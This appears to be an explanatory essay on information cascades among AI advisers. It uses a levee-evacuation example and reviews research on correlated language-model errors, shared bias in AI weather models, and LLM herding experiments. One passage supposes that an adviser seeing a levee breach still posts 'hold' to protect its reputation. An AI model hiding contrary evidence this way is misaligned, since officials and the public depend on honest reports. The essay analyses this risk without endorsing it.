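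The model has a single equilibrium, apart from how agents break ties. In the proof, a repeated alarm cancels a repeated all-clear, and a switch from alarm to all-clear cancels a switch back, because their likelihood ratios are reciprocals. The public belief can therefore take only a limited number of values, however long the log. At three of them, the next adviser ignores its signal and the belief stops moving. The belief reaches the first after an initial "hold", the second after enough "evacuate" posts, and the third when enough "hold" posts outweigh an initial "evacuate". At every other value, advisers post what their own signals indicate, and a few matching signals can always move the belief to one of these three values, so a herd eventually forms with probability one.

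### Why more correlation can mean fewer wrong herds

As s rises, if the number of posts needed for a herd stays the same, those posts contain less separate evidence and the herd is wrong more often. But at certain values of s, rational advisers start to wait for one more post, and the probability of a wrong herd drops abruptly.

In the example with a prior of 0.6, independent signals lead to a wrong herd 22.0% of the time. This probability rises to 25.5% at s = 0.29. It then drops just below s = 0.30 and drops further at s = 1/3, reaching 22.4% at s = 0.34 before it starts to rise again. Awaya and Krishna prove that this pattern of rises and drops repeats infinitely many times. As s approaches one, the probability of a wrong herd approaches 25.8%, and when all the signals are identical it jumps to 30%, the error rate of one adviser.

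Independent signals are the best case in this example, but the paper also proves that some correlation is better than none when the signals are only slightly more accurate than the prior. For instance, with a prior of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0.70, the chance of a wrong herd is 19.6% with independent signals and 16.3% if neighbours share a source 3% of the time. This small overlap has a large effect because the third adviser was already close to indifferent, so it uses its own signal if it discounts the second post even slightly.

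All of this requires the advisers to know s. Awaya and Krishna build that into their equilibrium, but an AI adviser may have no idea how often its predecessor used the same gauge. Suppose all the advisers assume that their signals are independent. They then join an "evacuate" herd after two posts, however high s is, and only the harmful effect remains. The formula from the paper, with the number of posts held at its value for independent signals, gives the last column here:

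| Probability that neighbours share a source | "Evacuate" posts in a row needed, if advisers know it | Wrong herd, if advisers know it | Wrong herd, if advisers assume independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 29% | 2 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 34% | 3 | 22.4% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 3 | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| 80% | 6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |

The advisers make the opposite mistake if they believe that s is 0.34 when the signals are independent. They then wait for a third post that they don't strictly need, and the probability of a wrong herd falls to 16.9%. The benefit therefore comes from the advisers' distrust of agreement, and the correlation itself only does harm. Designers could get that benefit by telling advisers to discount matching posts, without giving them a common source.

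Waiting has limited benefit in this example because in 12% of all cases the levee will fail and the first adviser has a false all-clear, which immediately starts a wrong "hold" herd, whatever anyone believes about s. These figures describe the long run, and with s = 0.8, nine advisers may well finish before any herd has formed.

Correlation also makes the log harder to interpret. Suppose ten advisers post "evacuate" and the eleventh posts "hold". Rational advisers with independent signals can't produce this log, so an observer would suspect a fault. With a high enough s, the eleventh post can be rational, because ten posts that probably rest on a few sources don't outweigh one new signal. Awaya and Krishna prove that any finite sequence of choices can occur for some degree of correlation, as long as it doesn't begin with the action the prior favours. Of the 256 possible nine-post logs that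 begin with "evacuate", only 9 can occur with independent signals and the prior of 0.6, but all 256 can occur if neighbours share a source at least 87% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know how the advisers' sources overlap therefore can't use the order of the posts alone to show that an adviser reasoned badly.

### Herding to protect a reputation

In the models so far, herds form with or without correlated signals. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, described a different kind of herding that they thought required correlation. In their model, managers invest one after another and care about looking competent rather than about profit. Smart managers receive informative signals and dumb ones receive noise, but nobody knows which managers are smart. Smart managers' signals are correlated because they reflect the same facts.

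Suppose each of two managers is smart with probability 0.5, smart managers always receive the same signal, and a dumb manager's signal is a coin toss. The probability that the second manager is smart rises to 60% if the two signals agree and falls to about 33% if they differ, because then at least one manager must be dumb. The second manager therefore has a reason to hide a signal that contradicts the first manager's decision. If both are wrong, they can share the blame. Scharfstein and Stein argued that without the correlation, both this motive and the herding would disappear.

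Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that with symmetric signals this is true only if the two states are exactly equally likely at the start. If one is even slightly more likely, the second manager sometimes herds with independent signals as well, because the market expects a smart manager to have received the signal that matches the more probable state. Once the first manager's choice has made one state look likely, reporting the opposite signal looks incompetent. Correlation between the signals strengthens this tendency to herd.

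They also found settings where herding does need correlation. In one, some signals reveal the state with certainty. If signals are independent, the managers eventually learn the truth, but if smart managers' signals are correlated, the second manager may hide even conclusive evidence that the first was wrong. In the levee example, the drone adviser could see water pouring through a breach and still post "hold". The motive to hide such evidence would have to come from how the city or a developer assesses the advisers, for example by replacing any that often disagree with the rest.

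## How often do AI systems trained on the same data make the same mistakes?

The common-source probability c in the levee example was an assumed number. Researchers have measured something close to it for language models by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. No model sees another's output in these tests, so copying can't explain the mistakes they share.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

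Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Using only these questions keeps accurate models from looking similar just because they both chose the correct answer.

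A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but models there chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

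On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement on their joint mistakes was 13.5 points higher. Buying advisers from different companies may therefore do little to prevent shared mistakes if the city buys the best model from each. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

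This measure is limited in the levee case because two wrong advisers always agree when the only answers are "evacuate" and "hold". The duty officer needs to know how often the advisers are both wrong at the same time.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two independent advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they agree in 58% of cases. At an accuracy of 0.95, independent advisers agree in 90.5% of cases. Raw agreement therefore rises as models improve, even if their errors are independent.

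An earlier measure called error consistency removes this effect:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two levee advisers share one signal half the time, they agree in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 79% of cases. Their error consistency is (0.79 − 0.58)/0.42 = 0.5, which equals c.

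*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this into a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Two models that give an option 51% and 49% make almost the same prediction, even though their top choices differ. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. It then applies the same correction, but calculates expected agreement as if each model split its probability of being wrong evenly among the wrong options.

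Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. They compared weaker models with stronger ones at one point in time, so the trend alone doesn't show that successive releases are becoming more similar.

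### Tempting answers and hard questions

Both studies assume that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. But some wrong answers result from common mistakes. If one option is what you get by forgetting to convert feet to metres, both models and people will choose it more often than the other wrong options. Kim and colleagues concede that accurate models may be more likely to choose wrong answers that are "closer" to correct, and that some questions are harder than others. They leave a measure that accounts for this to future work.

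Tests on school questions support the objection. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), when a small model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time. For a model over a hundred times larger, the figure was 59.3%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would match the students' most common error about a third of the time.

Models may make the same mistake because they share training or because the wrong answer is tempting, and both kinds of error are equally harmful to the officer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because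 changing the base model won't help with a question that misleads every model.

Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer, and they included that estimate in their baseline. They also measured how differently the two models write by checking how well a compression program could shorten their responses to unrelated prompts when it processed them together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.22, but questions that draw many models to the same wrong answer wouldn't produce it alone.

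The effect of question difficulty is harder to separate out. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards as the 2025 study. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then looked for agreement beyond what these estimates predicted. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

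However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own failures, so a question looks hard if every model shares a misconception about it. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them seemed to vanish, but it returned as they added other developers' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, and concluded that the HELM data can't show which account is right.

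One way to account for a question's difficulty is to measure it from people's answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct and the amount of disagreement as the difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent models with the same error rates at each level of difficulty. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale.

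The models in Kohli's data were also biased toward one answer. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", though that was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Still, questions that are easy for people can be hard for software, and a scale based on human difficulty would not identify those questions.

### Are errors still converging?

The newest models tested have strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares groups of models that each had to choose the better of two responses, on the same 400 pairs:

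| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The correlation among the leading models was almost unchanged after adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open-weight models. The group of eleven has by far the most independent evidence, but its majority vote is slightly less accurate than that of the three best models because it includes the votes of weaker models.

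Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the high correlation. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, three good models would all be marked wrong on those items. With a total error rate of 8% and otherwise independent errors, those items alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the open-weight models, but those models make so many errors of their own that this is a weak test for the best models.

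On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the same three models averaged only 71% accuracy, and their errors correlated at 0.60. Their majority vote was 68% accurate, below that average. Errors can therefore be highly correlated even on tasks where they are common, though the safety labels may also be disputable.

A mixture of model families helps less than the correlations suggest. The probability that two advisers with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong is

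p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation of their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. Pairs from the same family had an average r of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. For two levee advisers with error rates of 30%, that difference would lower the probability of a joint error from 16.6% to 14.5%. Lowering both error rates to 25% would help more, bringing it to 13% even at the higher correlation. In the experiment, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the order reversed, to 8.4% and 8.9%.

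Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All of the models failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have been right on those problems. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations underpredicted the number of problems that every model would fail, and the actual number was about two and a half times its prediction.

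Forecasting a flood is more like estimating a number than answering a multiple-choice question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when different small models made rough estimates of quantities, their errors correlated at 0.59. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same items. Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

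*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, but this figure is harder to interpret. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both record an error of 70 points because nobody could have known the outcome. The comparison figure for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research on other questions.

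None of these studies repeats one error test across several years of releases. The closest is *The One-Word Census* (2026), in which Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" (95% of answers were "oak"). Parikh found no overall trend towards conformity after adjusting for the models' size class. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist with successive releases, while the fifth generation of Claude became less so. The answers are harmless preferences, so they show at most that the models' habits are converging. The evidence supports the claim that leading models' errors are highly correlated in 2026, but it doesn't establish that the correlation is still rising.

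### Weather models that learned from one reconstruction

AI weather models are directly relevant to evacuation. Nearly all of them learn wholly or partly from the same dataset, ERA5, according to *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes ERA5 by feeding past observations into a physics-based weather model, which fills in what nobody measured. ERA5 is a reanalysis, an hourly reconstruction of the atmosphere since 1940, on a grid with cells about 28 kilometres wide at the equator.

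The ERA5 reanalysis understates the strength of tropical cyclones, partly because each grid cell holds an average, while a cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its eye. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, note that reanalyses underestimate these winds by more than coarse resolution alone would explain. Training a model to minimise average squared error, the usual objective, can worsen this underestimate because it favours typical weather over rare extremes.

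Suppose three advisers for a coastal city use different AI weather models, and all three forecast winds of 35 metres per second for a storm that will reach 50. The force of wind on water grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so a storm-surge calculation would start from about half the true force. If the models learned to underestimate wind speed in the same way, the second and third forecasts add no evidence that the storm will be weak.

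*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models on 178 past cyclones with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The better system for each storm was the one that gave more probability to the place where the storm actually went. Among 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, the AI model GenCast did better than the physics ensemble for 68% and FourCastNet 3 for 58%. Among 41 storms from 2025, the newer model FGN did better for about 90% and an updated GenCast for 78%.

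In the same test, the AI models predicted winds that were too weak, while the physics ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. Developers had further trained FGN and the updated GenCast on ECMWF's operational analyses, in which cyclones are stronger than in ERA5, but the storms these models predicted were still closer in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the weakness.

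Physics-based models also remain competitive in some other tests. Chalumeau and colleagues cite one benchmark in which an American physics ensemble beat AI ensembles on track forecasts, and a 2026 study in which physics models were better at forecasting record-breaking extremes. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller average five-day track error for the AI model FuXi (272 kilometres) than for ECMWF's physics model (382 kilometres), but they tested only twelve selected storms.

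Several models that all place a storm correctly have similar skill, and their agreement is useful. But if model after model forecasts winds that are too weak, that suggests a shared bias. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) write in *AIFS-TC* that AI models "dramatically underestimate intensity". A simple correction to one of them made it competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly. The correction's success supports the shared-bias explanation, since nobody can correct a random error in advance.

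In *DaYu-TC* (2026), one regional model reduced the maximum-wind errors of three other global models by 23–29% without retraining. This would be expected if the three err in the same way, but the finer regional grid would help even if they didn't. The system's own global model, which was trained with extra emphasis on extremes, had five-day wind errors 6–22% lower than those of other AI models on 16 cyclones. The training objective therefore seems to matter as well as the data, and an adviser that uses a corrected model may no longer share the bias.

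Other evidence is more ambiguous. Gupta and colleagues compared forecasts from seven AI models with readings from 458 Indian weather stations and found errors 15–45% larger than when they compared the same forecasts with ERA5. Testing a model against its own training source clearly makes it look more accurate. But a station measures one point and a model forecasts an average over a grid cell, so some of the gap would exist without any shared bias. The rainfall results are stronger evidence of shared bias. The forecasts of GraphCast and AIFS followed ERA5 more closely than they followed the rain gauges, and both models, along with GenCast, missed extreme rain in Kerala in late July 2022.

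### What counts as a private signal?

Gupta and colleagues started all seven models from identical data, yet the models' next-day temperature forecasts differed by several degrees in places. No model had separate evidence about that day's weather, so the differences came from training and design, which have no obvious counterpart in the 1992 cascade model.

In the Bikhchandani-Hirshleifer-Welch model, a signal is new evidence about the case at hand, and everyone knows how to interpret it. The closest equivalent for a trained AI system is its live input. Training determines both the system's estimates before any input arrives and how the input changes them.

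The initial belief needs separate treatment. Suppose that training has led two advisers to start from odds of 1:3 that a levee will fail. Each then receives an independent alarm with an accuracy of 0.7 and reports odds of 7:9, or 44%. Counting the shared starting odds once and both alarms gives

1/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/27, a probability of about 64%

A reader who multiplies the two reported odds counts the starting odds twice and gets 49:81, or 38%. Two reports that each favour "hold" can therefore justify "evacuate" together, but a reader can see this only by separating the live evidence from what the systems learned in training.

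Training can also give an adviser evidence that others lack. An adviser that learned from a region's own levee failures may recognise a seepage pattern that the others miss. But unlike a new gauge reading, what it learned stays the same from case to case, so if it misreads a pattern once, it will tend to misread it every time, and so will every adviser with the same training.

A second adviser can thus check two different things:

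| | Same training | Different training |
|---|---|---|
| Same live input | Neither (differences come only from randomness in the software) | The interpretation |
| Different live input | The measurement | Both |

Every model in the language-model tests above received the same question, so their correlations describe the top right cell, where advisers interpret the same input differently. Most of the levee advisers are in the bottom row because they use different instruments, and their errors might coincide less often than 0.56 suggests. But nine copies of one model reading nine instruments could all misinterpret them in the same way, and comparing different models would not reveal this.

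In practice, the private signal in the calculations with c corresponds to an adviser's blind answer, which combines live input and training. A benchmark can't give the value of c for a particular city. To estimate it, the city would have to compare its advisers' blind answers on past cases, giving each adviser the input it would have had at the time.

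## Do language models follow one another more than people do?

In the tests of shared mistakes, each model answered without access to the others' answers. Economists have spent three decades measuring how much weight people give to one another's choices, and their results provide a benchmark for language models that are given one another's answers.

### What people do with an urn

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Anderson and Holt turned the 1992 model into a game. A die roll chose one of two urns. Two thirds of the balls in urn A were light, and two thirds of those in urn B were dark. Six students took turns to look at one ball in private and then announce to the group which urn they thought it came from. Each correct answer earned $2. In the main version, early announcements made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them.

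People do follow others, but less often than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pools almost 30,000 decisions from 13 such experiments. A person who wants to be right should abandon her own signal once it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2:1. When following others was the better choice, most decisions still went with the participant's own signal.

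In Anderson and Holt's game, when a student's ball contradicts two matching announcements, the odds that the announcements are right are exactly 2:1. On the levee, where signals are 70% accurate, the odds are 7:3 if advisers follow their own signal in a tie. The average person would only just join the cascade at those odds.

This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps those who come later. Suppose the levee advisers required odds of 3:1 before abandoning their own signals. A cascade would then start only after a lead of three posts, and in a long line it would be right 93% of the time, compared with 84% when a lead of two is enough.

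Human cascades also tend to break. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, used lines of 20 and 40 people, much longer than Anderson and Holt's. Cascades kept forming, collapsing and forming again, and reversals went from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. Their explanation is that people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more. In an "evacuate" cascade on the levee, an adviser with an all-clear expects to lose much less by posting "hold" than an adviser with an alarm does, so a "hold" post probably comes from an all-clear and gives later advisers new evidence.

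### Traders that ignored the trend

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders see all earlier trades and may buy, sell or abstain. A white signal points to 100 and a blue one to 0, and each signal is correct with probability 0.7, as in the levee example. In each round, every trader states what it would do after either signal, and a computer then picks one trader to act. The experimenters can therefore see directly whether a choice depends on the signal, which is the formal test for a cascade.

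Unlike the levee advisers, the traders face a price. In the first version of the experiment, the price always equals 100 times the public belief, which removes any reason to herd. After two purchases, the price is 84. A trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70 and should sell, even though everyone else has been buying. The price already reflects the earlier traders' evidence, so only its own signal can give a trader an advantage.

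In the second version, the computer sets the price as if most trades were random, so the price moves slowly. After two purchases it is only about 58, while an informed trader with a bad signal values the asset at about 69, so that trader should ignore the signal and buy. In the third version, the price stays at 50, which makes the game equivalent to the 1992 model, and traders should follow the majority once purchases and sales differ by two.

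| Price | Does following others ever pay? | Decisions that followed the private signal | Same trade whatever the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts fully | No | People 46%, models 61% | People 19%, models 9% |
| Adjusts slowly | Yes | People 51%, models 97% | People 12%, models 0% |
| Fixed at 50 | Yes | Models over 99% | Models 0% |

(The professionals did not play the third version. In most of the remaining decisions, the trader acted on one signal and abstained on the other, or abstained after both.)

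Hansen and Lee call following the private signal "rational", but in the last two rows it is often a mistake. Herding would have been profitable in 37% and 38% of the models' decisions, and the models never did it. The price can therefore explain why they didn't herd in the first version, but not in the other two. The average participant in Weizsäcker's data also followed others too seldom, but still more often than these models did.

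The models' written explanations suggest why. In about 63% of them, the model valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Only 10–24% mentioned the trading history or the market trend. One model bought at a price of 15.52 despite a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30. The price and the signal together implied a value of about 7. Mistakes of this kind account for the 9% of trades in the first row, all of which went against the crowd. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, itself one of the models in the experiment, classified the explanations.)

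If nine levee advisers behaved like this, each would answer as if it hadn't seen the others' answers. Each adviser after the second would be less accurate than a rational one, but the duty officer would learn more from the nine answers together than from those of nine rational advisers.

The averages hide large differences between models. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37%. The main experiment also used only four sequences of eight rounds. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sequences, the share of trades made regardless of the signal rose from 9% to 20% in the first version, about the same as for people, though the models were still trading against the crowd. In the second version, the models did not herd in sequences of 20 rounds. Varying the value of each payoff unit from nothing to a million pounds made little difference.

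Hansen and Lee changed the models' behaviour by adding a sentence to the prompt that told them in which rounds it was optimal to "follow the herd". The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the second version and 48% in the third, and their average expected profit in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15 units. But Nova Pro still never herded in the second version, and some models herded in the third when they shouldn't have. A city that tells its advisers to maximise their individual accuracy could cause cascades in the same way.

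The colours of the signals also mattered. The results hardly changed when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the colours were reversed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, although the instructions stated what each colour meant. In the fixed-price version, Llama 3 bought whatever the signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only one of the four models that reasoned at length before answering, was largely unaffected.

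Llama 3's purchases would meet the formal definition of a cascade, but it also bought when purchases and sales were equal, so imitation can't fully explain its behavior. A test for cascades among advisers must therefore also include the answers they give without seeing one another's. For the levee, it would also be wise to check that no instrument uses green to mean danger.

### A music market run by language models

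A year later, a much larger experiment found strong herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi and three co-authors adapted the Music Lab, an online experiment from 2006 in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song, and some did not. Those who saw the counts were divided into eight separate markets so the researchers could see whether the same songs became popular in each one.

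The new version used 168,480 agents and 13 models. Each agent received a short profile with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one market of 1,440 agents who saw no recommendation counts, and 16 markets of 720 agents each who saw how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of those 16 markets listed the titles in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

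The main measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations in a market with its share when nobody saw any counts:

divergence = sum over all songs of (share with counts) × log(share with counts / share without counts)

The measure is zero if the counts change nothing. If two songs that would split the market equally end up with 90% and 10%, it is 0.37, using natural logarithms. The average across the 13 models was 1.19 under strong influence, about four times the human figure. Under weak influence, the models' average was about nine times the human figure.

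The early choices also lasted longer. The table gives two correlations for some of the models. The first is between songs' popularity in the markets with counts and in those without, and the second is between the choices of the first 30 agents and those of all later agents.

| | Weak: popularity without counts | Weak: first 30 | Strong: popularity without counts | Strong: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
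| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In the markets run by Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 of 720 agents determined the ranking almost completely, and the songs' appeal had little effect. The high figures for GPT-5 are less alarming because copies of one model tend to like the same songs, so the first 30 would predict the rest fairly well even if no agent followed another.

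Copies of the same model can also behave alike without seeing one another's choices. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, ran a small pilot of a game in which players win by choosing the less popular side. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to crowd onto the same side even though they all chose at the same time. Hashemi's main measure avoids this problem because the market without counts shows what the copies would have chosen without that information.

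Hashemi and colleagues also compared the first half of each market's recommendations with the second half. In 15 of the 16 human markets, the later choices were closer to the songs' independent appeal, so early errors in popularity shrank over time, as in the long urn experiments. Among the models' markets, some moved closer and others moved further away, with an average change near zero under strong influence. The errors might still have shrunk over a longer period.

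### Do better models herd less?

The average hides large differences between models, and more capable models tended to diverge less. The eight models that answer without extended reasoning diverged 3.2 times as far under strong influence as the five reasoning models. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a general capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people on another measure, how much the eight parallel markets differed from one another.

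So these 13 models herd more than people on average, though this is much less clear for the best of them. But lower susceptibility didn't guarantee that a market would correct itself.

Earlier findings on model size and conformity are mixed. Hashemi and colleagues cite one study in which larger models were more independent of their peers, and another in which larger models agreed more with the user. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that agreement rose with model size among agents that assess applications one after another. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to the first agent's decision passing down the line unchanged. But large models that read the same application might agree without influencing one another, so the agreement rate alone can't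 show how much they copied. Reasoning before answering also made a large difference in the music markets, and parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model does this.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference in herding between the two studies. Hansen and Lee's trading experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all from 2024 or early 2025. Hashemi and colleagues used none of these, and their models date from 2024 to early 2026. The older models in the trading experiment herded less, but if weaker models herd more, they should have herded more than most of the newer ones.

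A difference in the agents' private evidence is a more likely explanation. A trader knows that its signal is 70% accurate and can work out the asset's value in one line of arithmetic. An agent in the music market has to choose four songs from 48 titles before reading any lyrics. It can learn little about a song from the title, so a recommendation count may be the most useful information available. Increasing the number of songs each agent could read from four to twelve reduced the average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75. Some of that fall is arithmetic, because an agent's twelve choices can't all be the same four songs, but it fits the explanation.

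The form of the question may matter too. Hansen and Lee ask for two decisions together, one for each possible signal, which draws attention to the signal. The professionals answered the same question, so the comparison is fair, but an emergency adviser would receive only one signal. The music market instead shows the counts next to every title, and DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning the researchers could read, referred to popularity in every case they logged.

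The studies also differ in that Hansen and Lee look at single decisions, while Hashemi and colleagues look at a market in which small influences can add up. Suppose all 48 songs were equally appealing and 10% of recommendations went to the four leading songs only because they were leading. The four songs' combined share would double, from 8% to 17.5%, even though the other 90% of recommendations were uninfluenced. But the divergence would be only about 0.04. To reach 1.19 in this simplified market, about two thirds of recommendations would have to go to the leaders regardless of appeal. Small effects adding up therefore can't explain most of the difference, and many of the models must have relied heavily on the counts.

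The music market also has no correct answer. An agent that recommends a popular song to strangers may be making a sensible guess about their taste, so a large divergence doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly. The human comparison is also inexact. People listened to recordings and chose how many to try, whereas the agents read lyrics and always tried four. People were also much more likely to pick the song at the top of a list, which probably inflates the human figure under strong influence. The gap between models and people could therefore be wider than it looks. Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched human experiment and note that each of their markets contained copies of just one model.

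The levee advisers could resemble the subjects of either study. An adviser reading a pressure sensor with a known error rate is much like the trader, while one judging a blurred drone picture alongside eight earlier posts is more like the agent choosing among song titles. Advisers would then be most likely to herd when their own evidence is hardest to interpret.

### How readily a model changes its answer

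Experiments with a single model support this. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) asked a model multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability it gave to each option, and then asked again after showing it a made-up answer from another agent. The model switched to that answer in 48% of cases when it was the model's own second choice, and in 29% when it was the option the model considered least likely.

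How often the model switched depended strongly on the type of question. When the other agent's answer was the model's second choice, the model switched on 9% of fairly easy science questions, 51% of harder exam questions and 69% of questions about political and social opinions.

Cho and colleagues conclude that a model switches most often when it has little confidence in its own answer and much in its peer's. But "confidence in the peer" here means the probability the model gave to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer, so both measures come from the same set of probabilities. The finding is therefore that the model switches most readily when it already considered the two answers almost equally likely. A Bayesian would do the same if the peer had evidence of its own, but this peer had none, and accuracy on the factual questions fell when the peer gave the model's second choice.

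The way peers' answers were presented also affected how often the model switched. When it read a count or a percentage, it switched often if most peers disagreed with it and rarely if most agreed. When it read the answers one by one, it rarely switched once three peers had agreed with its original answer. Switching increased most when the answers included reasons and when the peers who disagreed were listed before those who agreed. A log that opens with a summary such as "five advisers say evacuate" could therefore have a different effect from the same five posts shown in order.

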